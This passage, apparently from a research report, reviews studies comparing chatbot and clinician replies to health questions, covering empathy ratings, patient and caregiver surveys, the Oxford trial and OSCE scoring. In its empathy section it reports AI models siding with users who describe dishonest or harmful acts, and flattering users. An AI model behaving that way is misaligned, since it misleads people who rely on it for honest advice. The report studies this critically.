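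Three health professionals from a team of five read each question with both replies, which were in random order and had giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. They chose the better reply and rated the quality of the information. They then rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" on a five-point scale: not empathetic, slightly empathetic, moderately empathetic, empathetic or very empathetic.

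ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.15. When the three raters' scores were averaged, 88 of ChatGPT's answers (45.1%) scored as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with nine of the physicians' (4.6%). The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations.

One pair of replies shows what raters scored as empathetic. Someone had swallowed a toothpick and was afraid of dying. The physician said that it had probably reached the intestines, that many people swallow razor blades and toothpicks without trouble, and that the person should go to an emergency room if a stomach ache developed. ChatGPT called the worry natural, said twice that serious harm was highly unlikely, listed symptoms to watch for and ended with more reassurance. It scored 4.33 for empathy and the physician scored 2.00. The raters did not check the answers for accuracy, so ChatGPT's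 reassurance could raise its empathy score whether or not it was medically justified.

The scale is also lopsided. Four of its five options describe the reply as at least somewhat empathetic, and none lets a rater call the sympathy false or unwelcome.

### What the forum comparison could not show

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They had not piloted or validated the empathy question. The five raters were co-authors and, although blinded, may well have recognised a chatbot's style. No patients gave ratings, and the team warns that patients might judge empathy differently.

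As in the OMNI pilot, the physicians were forum volunteers, so their replies are weak evidence of how doctors write to their own patients. The volunteers had no medical records or earlier conversations to draw on, and no duty to follow up.

Length is harder to dismiss or correct for. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. When the team looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' replies, the preference for ChatGPT fell from 78.6% to 62.0%. But that quarter started at about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168, so the comparison reduced the difference in length without removing it. Physicians' replies were short outside the forum too, averaging 66 words in the 163 exchanges that Luo and colleagues took from a hospital's messaging system.

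Longer replies may only seem more caring, or they may contain more care, since acknowledging a fear takes a sentence. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 people rated replies to nine scenarios for compassion. ChatGPT and Claude both averaged 4.1 out of 5, and health professionals averaged 2.6. Longer replies typically scored higher. But the professionals, who were recruited online, spent only 8 to 15 minutes on all nine scenarios, or less than two minutes on each, so effort and length are hard to separate here too.

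### What the reviews add up to

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons published in 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals. The other two comparisons were in dermatology.

The team could pool 13 studies, all of ChatGPT. Because the studies used different scales, it converted each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD):

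SMD = (chatbot's mean score − professionals' mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

The pooled standardised mean difference was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen chatbot reply has about a 73% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human one. This figure is Φ(0.87 / √2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value.

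The average conceals very different results. The review's I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences and not chance, was 97%. A selection of the studies shows the spread:

| Setting | Who wrote the human replies | SMD |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' complaints | Patient relations officers | 2.08 |
| Reddit health questions (Ayers and colleagues) | Volunteer physicians | 1.91 |
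| Questions about thyroid disease | Surgeons | 1.42 |
| Hospital reception | Nurses | 0.79 |
| Messages to an internal medicine service | The patients' own care teams | 0.48 |
| Questions from neurology patients | Neurologists | 0.15 |
| Messages to dermatologists | The patients' own dermatologists | −0.99 |

In only two of the 15 studies (the internal medicine and dermatology rows) did professionals answer their own patients with access to their records. The internal medicine study modestly favoured the chatbot. The dermatology study strongly favoured the doctors, though only its physician raters found a significant difference. Two studies are too few to settle the matter, but the chatbots' large advantages all come from settings where the human writer did not know the patient.

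Only the neurology study used CARE. Its difference of 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50 is the smallest in the chatbots' favour. The gap may be smaller because CARE is a fuller instrument, but the study used just four questions, and its raters were stand-ins for patients. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher than the professionals' answers, but its brief ones did not. This fits the suspicion that longer answers get higher scores, although the study was too small to establish that the brief answers were no better than the professionals'.

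*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies and found a similar SMD of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). Both this review and the earlier one include the Reddit and neurology studies, so they are only partly independent. The 2026 review also gives the Reddit result as an odds ratio of about 9.8, but that figure is the ratio of the two percentages. The odds ratio would be about 17.

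Public accounts can make the evidence sound firmer than it is. In *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, an article for general readers, Howick (2025) describes the review of 15 studies as based on validated assessment tools. According to the review itself, which Howick co-wrote, 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated tools.

### Psychiatrists and lay readers score differently

The first review included no models newer than GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the Reddit study's question to eight later models in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*. In February 2026, they gave each model 48 common questions about mental illness, drawn from earlier research, web searches and hospital consultations.

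Two psychiatrists and two volunteers without medical training rated every answer. The volunteers imagined themselves as people looking for help. A third member of each group helped settle disagreements. The team told all raters to consider whether a reader would feel understood, respected, supported and free from judgement, and to ignore accuracy and readability. The table gives the share of answers rated empathetic or very empathetic.

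| Model | Psychiatrists | Lay volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 54.2% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Think | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Think | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The psychiatrists gave a high rating to 28% of the 384 answers, and the volunteers to 12%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the volunteers applied stricter standards. But each group had only two regular raters, so the difference could equally come from one generous psychiatrist or one strict volunteer. The ranking of the models is somewhat more reliable, because both groups rated the same two models highest.

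Even in the psychiatrists' ratings, seven of the eight models scored below the 45.1% that GPT-3.5 reached in 2022. The lower scores are not good evidence that chatbots have become colder, because many of the 48 questions asked for general information, which gives a model less to respond to than a frightened person's story does. The raters in the Reddit study also saw each ChatGPT answer beside a physician's much shorter one, which probably made ChatGPT's answer look warmer. "Moderately empathetic" has no fixed meaning, so scores from different studies are not comparable, even when raters are asked the same question.

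### What makes a reply seem empathetic

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) re-examined the Reddit replies to find which features were associated with high ratings. Trained students, who did not know that chatbots were involved, coded the replies to 65 of the questions for 13 features, each on a three-point scale.

ChatGPT's replies expressed more validation, reassurance and praise for seeking help, but the largest differences were in other qualities. The physicians seemed much more rushed than ChatGPT (2.42 against 1.11). ChatGPT scored higher for personalised, active listening (2.41 against 1.56), for collaborative language and for encouraging follow-up. Its replies were also more structured (2.04 against 1.29), with step-by-step guidance and a clear breakdown of what to do.

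Organisation may affect an empathy score. Ruben and colleagues grouped features of the replies and checked which groups predicted ratings from members of the public. For physicians' replies, one group that significantly predicted ratings combined structure with encouraging follow-up. For ChatGPT's replies, the group containing structure did not significantly predict ratings, perhaps because most of them were already well structured. A physician who put the same sympathetic words into a clearer order might therefore get a higher mark for empathy, and readers could not tell why from the score. Length also complicates this analysis, since a reply four times as long has more room for every feature on the list.

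The public also rated quality, trust, how good the reply was and how much they would like a doctor to answer them that way. All four followed the same pattern as empathy. Readers may have formed one general impression and based all five ratings on it. The ratings in the Reddit study were less closely related, with a correlation between quality and empathy of 0.59 for physicians' replies and 0.32 for ChatGPT's.

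### The same text with a different label

Most comparisons hide the author, but a patient who uses a chatbot knows what it is, and many researchers think hospitals should disclose when AI has drafted a message. Ruben and colleagues therefore varied the label as well as the text. Their 1,454 participants, all in the US, each read one reply, imagined that they had asked the question, and were told either truly or falsely who had written it. Average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

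| | Told it was a physician | Told it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's text | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's text | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Raters scored a reply about 0.3 points lower when they believed a chatbot had written it. The difference in the text itself was worth about one point in ChatGPT's favour, so its replies still scored higher when every reply was correctly labelled (3.30 against 2.58).

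*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* kept the advice the same and varied only its stated source. People rated advice attributed to a human as more empathetic than advice attributed to AI (by 0.27 standard deviations) and more reliable (by 0.28). Advice attributed to a human working with AI scored no better than advice attributed to AI alone. The label did not change ratings of how easy the advice was to understand, but it seems to affect how much readers think the author cares about them.

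The effect also appears outside medicine. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine studies of emotional support, in which 6,282 participants found identical AI replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which people rated supposedly human replies as less empathetic the more they suspected AI had edited them. A doctor who signs a polished AI draft could get the same reaction.

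Labels do not always change how people respond to an AI system, though. In an experiment that did not concern health, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a system that tended to flatter its users. A plain notice that the system was AI made no significant difference to how people saw it, possibly because they already knew. Explicit warnings about flattery reduced trust slightly, but people felt just as understood, validated and cared for.

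### Whether chatbots have closed the gap

The case that chatbots now match or exceed clinicians in written empathy rests on repeated findings. The result holds for most specialties in the reviews, and whether the raters are health professionals, students or members of the public. Ruben and colleagues found that it also holds when replies are correctly labelled as AI or human. Chatbots may still match humans even where labels lower their ratings more. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when both were correctly labelled.

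Critics reply that a one-question score rewards empathetic phrasing. Luo and colleagues provide some support for this in a study meant to help doctors. Language models edited physicians' replies to sound more empathetic while keeping the medical content, and the edited versions received higher empathy ratings. If tone alone can raise the score, a high score is poor evidence that the writer has understood the patient or planned anything helpful. Luo and colleagues also cite research in which models repeated the same empathetic phrases, and the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) likewise describes AI responses as "templatic".

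Quartz, a business news site, adds that some of the warmth may be agreement with the user. In a test it cites, 11 leading models took the user's side 49% more often than people did, even when the user described something dishonest or harmful. Nobody has shown that this inflated the medical ratings, but a scale with no option for misplaced reassurance could not have detected it.

In the coded replies, ChatGPT's lead was larger for personalised listening than for validation, reassurance or praise. This is the best answer to the complaint about phrases, because it means the replies did more than add sympathetic openings. It is also unfair to compare chatbots with an ideal doctor, since Ayers and colleagues note that clinicians often rely on canned responses themselves. Howick blames working conditions, arguing that health systems have turned doctors into robots. On this view, the low scores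 for humans reflect a real problem worth fixing, whether or not the chatbot is sincere.

That answer works for tone but only partly for fit. A reply can address every detail in a message and still miss what matters about the person who sent it. Luo and colleagues used a model to classify their 163 messages from prostate cancer patients, and it classified 91.4% as needing information from the patient's own record, such as test results or past treatment. A man who asks whether his latest result is normal gets little from a kind paragraph about what such results usually mean, but a rater who hasn't seen his record could still rate that paragraph "very empathetic". Access to records would remove some of the chatbot's disadvantage, but raters would need the same access to judge whether it had used them well.

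The available studies also can't show whether empathy lasts. Richter and colleagues found no study that directly assessed long-term trust. Quartz cites a pooled analysis of 295 psychotherapy studies, with more than 30,000 patients, in which the bond between therapist and patient was one of the most consistent predictors of whether treatment worked. Psychotherapy depends on that bond more than a single health question does, and one good reply may be enough for the latter.

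Many health worries last longer than a single exchange. Suppose a woman writes three times in a fortnight about the same lump, and each reply begins by saying how understandable her concern is. Three raters who each see only one reply might all give it a 4 for empathy. But by the third reply, the woman could reasonably conclude that nobody had read her first two messages.

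## What patients and caregivers report, and how they fare with the answers

Clinicians and volunteers who rate an answer on a patient's behalf have to guess how the patient would react to it. Some researchers ask patients and family caregivers instead. Others give people a chatbot and check what they decide after using it. These two kinds of study can produce different results, because a person can be pleased with an answer and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

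### A survey of 191 caregivers

Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, surveyed US caregivers about common childhood infections such as flu and ear infections. They compiled 40 questions, which clinicians at Children's Hospital Los Angeles checked, and had GPT-4o answer each one in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each of the 191 caregivers evaluated two answers to each of three questions, for a total of 1,146 evaluations. They rated their satisfaction with eight qualities of each answer and with the answer as a whole, from 1 to 5, and wrote what they liked and disliked.

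Before seeing any answers, the caregivers rated how important each quality was to them. More than 80% gave accuracy and credibility a high or very high rating. Empathy came last, and nearly half said it had low or very low importance. (They could place no more than three qualities at any one level, so some qualities had to come out low.)

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how strongly each quality was associated with overall satisfaction when the other seven ratings stayed the same, and reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. One extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 2.53. If a caregiver had a 50% chance of rating an answer at least 4 overall, the extra point would raise the odds from 1 to 2.53, which is a chance of 2.53 /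 3.53, or 72%. The table shows the same calculation for each quality.

| Quality | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | A 50% chance becomes | Importance before seeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) | 72% | Middle |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) | 68% | Middle |
| Accuracy | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) | 64% | Highest |
| Readability/style | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) | 64% | Low |
| Credibility | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 60% | Highest |
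| Empathy/warmth | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) | 60% | Lowest |
| Clarity | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) | 59% | Middle |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) | 51% | Middle |

Usefulness, which covered next steps and signs of urgency, was the best predictor of satisfaction. But its interval overlaps with the one for accuracy, so it is uncertain which of the two predicts satisfaction better. Usefulness is also close in meaning to satisfaction, and someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything.

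Caregivers could rate only how correct an answer seemed, and they mostly agreed that the answers seemed correct. Because these ratings hardly varied, they can't explain much of why caregivers liked some answers and disliked others. The figures therefore don't show that caregivers cared little about accuracy.

Comprehensiveness was the only quality without a statistically significant association (odds ratio 1.05). Huang and colleagues defined it as the breadth of an answer and thoroughness as its depth, and they acknowledge that the two are close. The odds ratio therefore reflects the value of extra breadth once an answer has enough depth. It is still a reason for caution about checklist rubrics, which tend to award points for each additional item an answer covers.

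### Too long, and not enough detail

The caregivers' comments help explain the regression. In 120 of 415 negative comments, caregivers said the answer was too long or slow to get to the point, and in 116 they said it lacked detail. The most common theme in the positive comments was that an answer was straight to the point (159 of 443).

The complaints that answers were too long and that they lacked detail are compatible, because caregivers who asked for more detail usually wanted something specific. Some wanted to know which symptoms to watch for and when to see a doctor. Others wanted a source, or a reason for the advice. One compared a bare list of recommendations to "the Temu answer to an Amazon question". Another imagined reading a long reply while looking after a sick child and being "overwhelmed by too much fluff".

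Chatbots give long answers by default. Burns and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, put 100 questions from a telehealth website to two chatbots without special instructions. GPT-4o's answers averaged 477 words and those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 889, while the answers from the website's physicians averaged 194.

Several caregivers suggested starting with a short answer and letting the reader ask for more. Huang and colleagues recommend that chatbots offer specific follow-ups, such as an explanation of when a symptom becomes urgent. A rubric that scores a single reply, as in the OMNI pilot, would penalise this approach. But the survey used fixed text, so it is unknown whether the caregivers would have asked the right follow-up questions.

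### Warmth and disclaimers

Caregivers disagreed about empathy more than about any other quality. They praised a warm or natural tone in 118 comments, called answers cold in 77 and called them overly empathetic in 37. Eighteen caregivers rejected any display of empathy from an AI system. Some found it fake or patronising, and some said it made them trust the medical information less. One didn't want an urgent answer "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table".

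The score alone would not have revealed this split, because a low rating for warmth could mean the answer was too cold or too warm. The scale in the Reddit study has no way to record too much warmth. Asking whether the tone was too cold, about right or too warm would separate the two complaints.

Preferences also depended on the situation. Some caregivers welcomed warmth when a question was frightening but wanted a crisp, professional tone when they needed to act fast. Comments on disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" were similarly mixed, with 23 favourable and 18 unfavourable. Caregivers tended to find the disclaimers responsible in answers about doses or serious symptoms, but redundant or dismissive in answers about basic facts. A checklist item that awards a point whenever an answer recommends a doctor would miss that difference.

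### How organisation lost its own score

The survey can't show how much organisation mattered, because the researchers merged it with other qualities before the main study. They had drawn more than 20 qualities from earlier frameworks, which was too many to ask about. They removed those that needed medical expertise or more than one session to judge, then tested the rest on 40 caregivers and looked for ratings that duplicated one another.

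Their measure was the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The researchers set a cut-off of 5 for the variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other ratings predict a given rating. A value above 5 means that they predict more than 80% of its variation (R² > 0.8). Several qualities exceeded the cut-off. Readability correlated strongly with style and formatting, so the researchers combined them into one item covering "tone, structure, and formatting".

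This is sound practice for a regression, which can't separate the effects of two ratings that nearly always move together. But the ratings may have moved together because of the answers used in the pilot. If most well-structured answers were also pleasant to read, caregivers had little chance to rate the two qualities differently. They might still be able to tell a friendly but disorganised answer from a curt but orderly one.

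The odds ratio of 1.75 for readability and style could reflect structure, tone or both, and tone overlaps with the separate item on warmth. The comments are better evidence that organisation mattered. Caregivers called answers readable and well organised in 97 comments and hard to follow in 73. The researchers' description of the "too long" theme also mentions difficulty finding the useful information, which better headings or a different order might partly fix without shortening the answers.

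### When patients and clinicians rate the same text

Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, compared parents' and physicians' reviews of AI-written summaries. They used GPT-4o mini to write plain-language summaries for families from the notes of 50 children in a heart intensive care unit. Two cardiologists and two parents of heart patients reviewed each summary.

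Parents gave the summaries 3.25 to 3.36 out of 4 on three questions about helpfulness. Physicians gave them 2.97 for how helpful the summaries would be to a family. The difference was statistically significant but small. Helpfulness was the only quality both groups rated, so the study can't show whether they disagreed about readability, which only parents judged, or accuracy, which only physicians judged. The parents were also reading about other people's children, which Han and colleagues say removed the emotional connection.

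The gap was much larger in a study of messages from cancer patients in China. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients With Cancer*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 written consultations from 17 oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. A panel of three oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients then rated both sets of replies without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often each panel gave a reply one of the top two empathy ratings.

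| What the patient asked for | Panel | Oncologists' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| An explanation of symptoms or test results | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Help with a treatment decision | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Help with a treatment decision | Patients | 70% | 17% |

The researchers would have concluded that the chatbot was more empathetic in both situations if they had used only the oncologists' ratings. But the patients saw little difference in explanations and strongly preferred the oncologists' replies about treatment. They rated 93% of those replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of the chatbot's.

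One possible reason is that patients facing a treatment decision see a clear recommendation as a form of care, while other oncologists look mainly for sympathetic wording. This is a guess, because the study didn't collect reasons. The patients rated the oncologists higher on completeness, trust and empathy, and a general impression may have influenced all three ratings. Fatigue may also have affected the ratings, since each patient had to rate two sets of replies for each of about 426 consultations.

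The two panels also used "completeness" differently. Oncologists judged whether a reply left out anything clinically significant, and rated 98% of the chatbot's treatment replies fully complete. Patients judged whether the reply had addressed all the questions, and rated only 65% of the same replies at least moderately complete.

Patients sometimes prefer a chatbot's answers to those written by people. For *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* (2026), Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues recruited 328 patients in hospital radiology departments in Switzerland, the US and Lebanon. Each patient read two unlabelled answers to one of five questions, the first taken from a specialist website and the other from GPT-3.5. On seven-point scales, patients rated the chatbot's answers higher for satisfaction (by 0.70 points), trust (0.65), reassurance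 (0.51) and comprehensibility (0.27).

The patients said in 16 comments that the chatbot's answers were too long, but in 57 that the website's were too superficial. The chatbot had its largest advantage on the question where its answer was nine times as long as the website's. The caregivers, who also complained about length, had compared one chatbot answer with another, while these patients compared a long answer with a few sentences. Whether an answer seems too long may therefore depend partly on the alternative.

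Patients also called the website's answers impersonal more often than the chatbot's (19 remarks versus 6). Only 11 of the 287 coded remarks were about structure, including one from a patient who wanted key points in bold. Jankowski and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of tone, structure and length.

### Answers that patients liked and experts questioned

One radiology question was whether a mother needs to stop breastfeeding after a CT scan with iodine contrast. According to the website's answer, which cited American College of Radiology guidelines, the contrast is considered safe for mother and baby, but a worried mother could choose to wait 24 hours. According to the chatbot's answer, the usual recommendation was to stop for a short period, which might lead a mother to interrupt breastfeeding for no good reason. Patients rated the chatbot's answer higher for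 satisfaction (5.9 against 4.7), trust (5.3 against 4.2) and reassurance (5.5 against 4.5).

The patients had no way to check either answer. A layperson's trust rating measures how believable an answer is, which can have little to do with whether it is right.

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) tested the same problem on a larger set of questions. Sixty-four patients and 15 physicians in Germany rated GPT-4's answers to 100 questions from an online health forum. Three physicians in the relevant specialty judged each answer, and 16 of the 100 were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one physician. The physicians rated the flagged answers less useful than the others (3.93 against 4.59 out of 5), but the patients rated them just as useful and empathetic as the rest.

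The physicians' lower scores partly reflect the study's design, because the people who flagged an answer also rated it. The physicians often disagreed about harm, since only one answer had a flag from more than one of them. Some faults were subtle, such as failing to mention that very large gallstones carry a higher risk of cancer. The physicians also flagged harmful advice less often in the chatbot's answers than in those of the forum's experts. The study is good evidence that patients' ratings can't replace a safety check, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was the riskier source.

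### The Oxford trial

Ratings also don't show whether people make better decisions with a chatbot than without one. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

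Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the right course of action for each. One scenario described a student with a sudden, severe headache. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. They chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

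| Model | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Model with a user: mentioned one in the conversation | Model alone: chose the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Chatbot users chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

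The comparison with models working alone is somewhat unfair to the participants. The models received the complete text of each case, and no patient describes an illness that thoroughly. The scoring also required only one match with the doctors' list, which favours anyone who names more conditions. The control group faced the same task and scoring, so the comparison with them avoids these problems and is stronger evidence that the chatbots didn't help.

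### Where the advice got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition less often when a participant described the case than when the models received its full text. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later.

Participants also struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

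Some of the errors came from the models. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in the UK.

Better organisation might help with the second stage. A reply that puts the most urgent possibility first and explains what would rule it out gives the reader more information to base a decision on than a plain list of three conditions. The trial didn't vary how the models presented their suggestions, so it can't show how much this would help.

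A rubric score for a single answer doesn't capture well what users report or how they fare with the answer. In HealthBench, for example, the user's messages are already written, so if they leave out a symptom, they leave it out for every model. A grader can reward a model for asking about the symptom, but no user replies. Graders also score only the text, so a model can get points for naming the correct condition whether or not a reader would have noticed it.

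Bean and colleagues checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted their results. For one, they selected 236 questions from MedQA, the collection of exam questions, to match the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

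The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3%. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the runs were either all right or all wrong. The scenarios that were hard for real people were mostly different from those that were hard for the simulated patients.

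The three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. They may ask better questions and give more consistent advice, but they don't necessarily fix either stage. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a newer consumer service from OpenAI, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. The test used written cases, so there was no user who might leave out information.

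### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

Doctors don't expect patients to know which details matter, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new patients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper argues that most evaluations of medical chatbots skip this questioning because they start from a case that someone has already organised.

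Google researchers have since tested chatbots that conduct the interview. For *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), they recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. Unlike the Oxford participants, these participants described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two asked standard questions from medical training, such as when the symptom began and what made it worse, and two chose their own questions.

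Some participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and physicians checked 517 of these cases. They counted the chatbot as correct if its list of five possible conditions included the reported diagnosis. The versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard questions (77.5%) and the chatbot's own questions (72.1%).

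The study is good evidence that the first stage of failure in the Oxford trial can be partly fixed. It also supports the view of the caregivers who preferred a conversation to one exhaustive answer.

Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what participants understood or did next. Someone who received the right condition in a list of five still had to choose among the five, and many of the Oxford participants went wrong at that step. The reported diagnoses may also contain errors, and the researchers could check the chatbot's accuracy only for people who had received a diagnosis.

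Evidence about what people do after consulting a chatbot is scarce. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) found that research on using chatbots to decide whether to seek care relied largely on what people said they intended to do. The need for better evidence is growing. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

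Results could differ in either direction among people who are actually ill. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on AI voices and self-diagnosis that also used invented cases, notes that people with symptoms of their own might hold more firmly to an explanation they fear or hope for, and might also trust their own bodies over a general recommendation. A paid volunteer reading a chatbot's advice about an invented headache has no pain or fear to make the reading harder, and loses nothing by misunderstanding it.

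## Checklists and overall judgements in medical examinations

For decades, medical schools have tested students with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which actors play patients and examiners score each consultation. Many examiners use checklists much like HealthBench's. In the 1990s, researchers found that experienced doctors could score lower on these checklists than trainees, which started a long argument about whether an examiner's overall judgement is a better measure. Google has since tested a medical chatbot, AMIE, in a similar examination.

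### How the examination works

An OSCE often has 8 to 12 stations, as Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, the paper that introduced AMIE. At each station, an actor plays a patient with a particular illness and history. The candidate has a fixed time to complete a task, such as taking a history or making a diagnosis, and then moves to the next.

Examiners can score a candidate's performance with a checklist of actions, such as asking whether a pain spreads to the arm, or with an overall rating. An overall rating, which medical educators call a global rating, is a judgement of the whole performance or of a few broad aspects of it.

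Some medical schools combine checklists with overall judgements. At the school described in *Exploring the introduction of entrustment rating scales*, a clinical checklist makes up 70% of the mark for each station and a communication rating makes up 30%. Candidates need an average of 60% to pass. Someone who averaged 90% on the checklists and 0% on communication would score 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 = 63% and pass.

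### When experience lowers the score

Examiners have often applied overall judgements as consistently as checklists, even though checklists sound more objective. In *The risks of thoroughness* (1996), Cunnington, Neville and Norman tested 96 students at eight stations. Examiners scored 39 students with detailed checklists and gave the other 57 a single overall rating per station. The two methods were equally reliable, both between examiners and between stations.

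Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with overall ratings by testing 53 surgical residents, who carried out procedures on models at eight 15-minute stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while the other gave only the rating. Reliability between stations, which is high when people who do well at one station also do well at the others, was 0.79 for checklists, 0.89 for ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for ratings alone. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the ratings raised this to 71%. The surgeons evidently noticed signs of skill that the checklists left out. The residents had no patients to talk to, so the study doesn't show how well either method measures empathy.

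In a study reported in 1999, Brian Hodges and colleagues asked 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors to interview two actors playing psychiatric patients. The experienced doctors received the highest overall ratings but the lowest checklist scores.

The usual explanation is that experts ask fewer, better-chosen questions. Suppose a checklist for a patient with headaches has 20 questions worth one point each. A student asks 18 of them in the order she learned them and scores 90%. An experienced doctor hears early that the headaches come with nausea and flashing lights, asks nine questions that follow from this, and spends the rest of the time finding out what the patient is afraid of. He scores 45%, although an examiner might well think his consultation was better.

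Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues looked for this difference in recorded interviews by groups of the same size and type, and reported the results in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002). They classified everything the interviewers said. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the experts'. In every 90 utterances, that is about 68 questions for students and 60 for experts, a much smaller gap than in the invented example. Only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups.

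The experts' advantage may therefore have come mostly from which questions they asked and when. Hodges and colleagues recommended giving credit for empathic comments, summaries, and the sequence and organisation of questions. They also concluded that the patterns that distinguish experts were too subtle to count and classify, so a longer checklist might not capture them.

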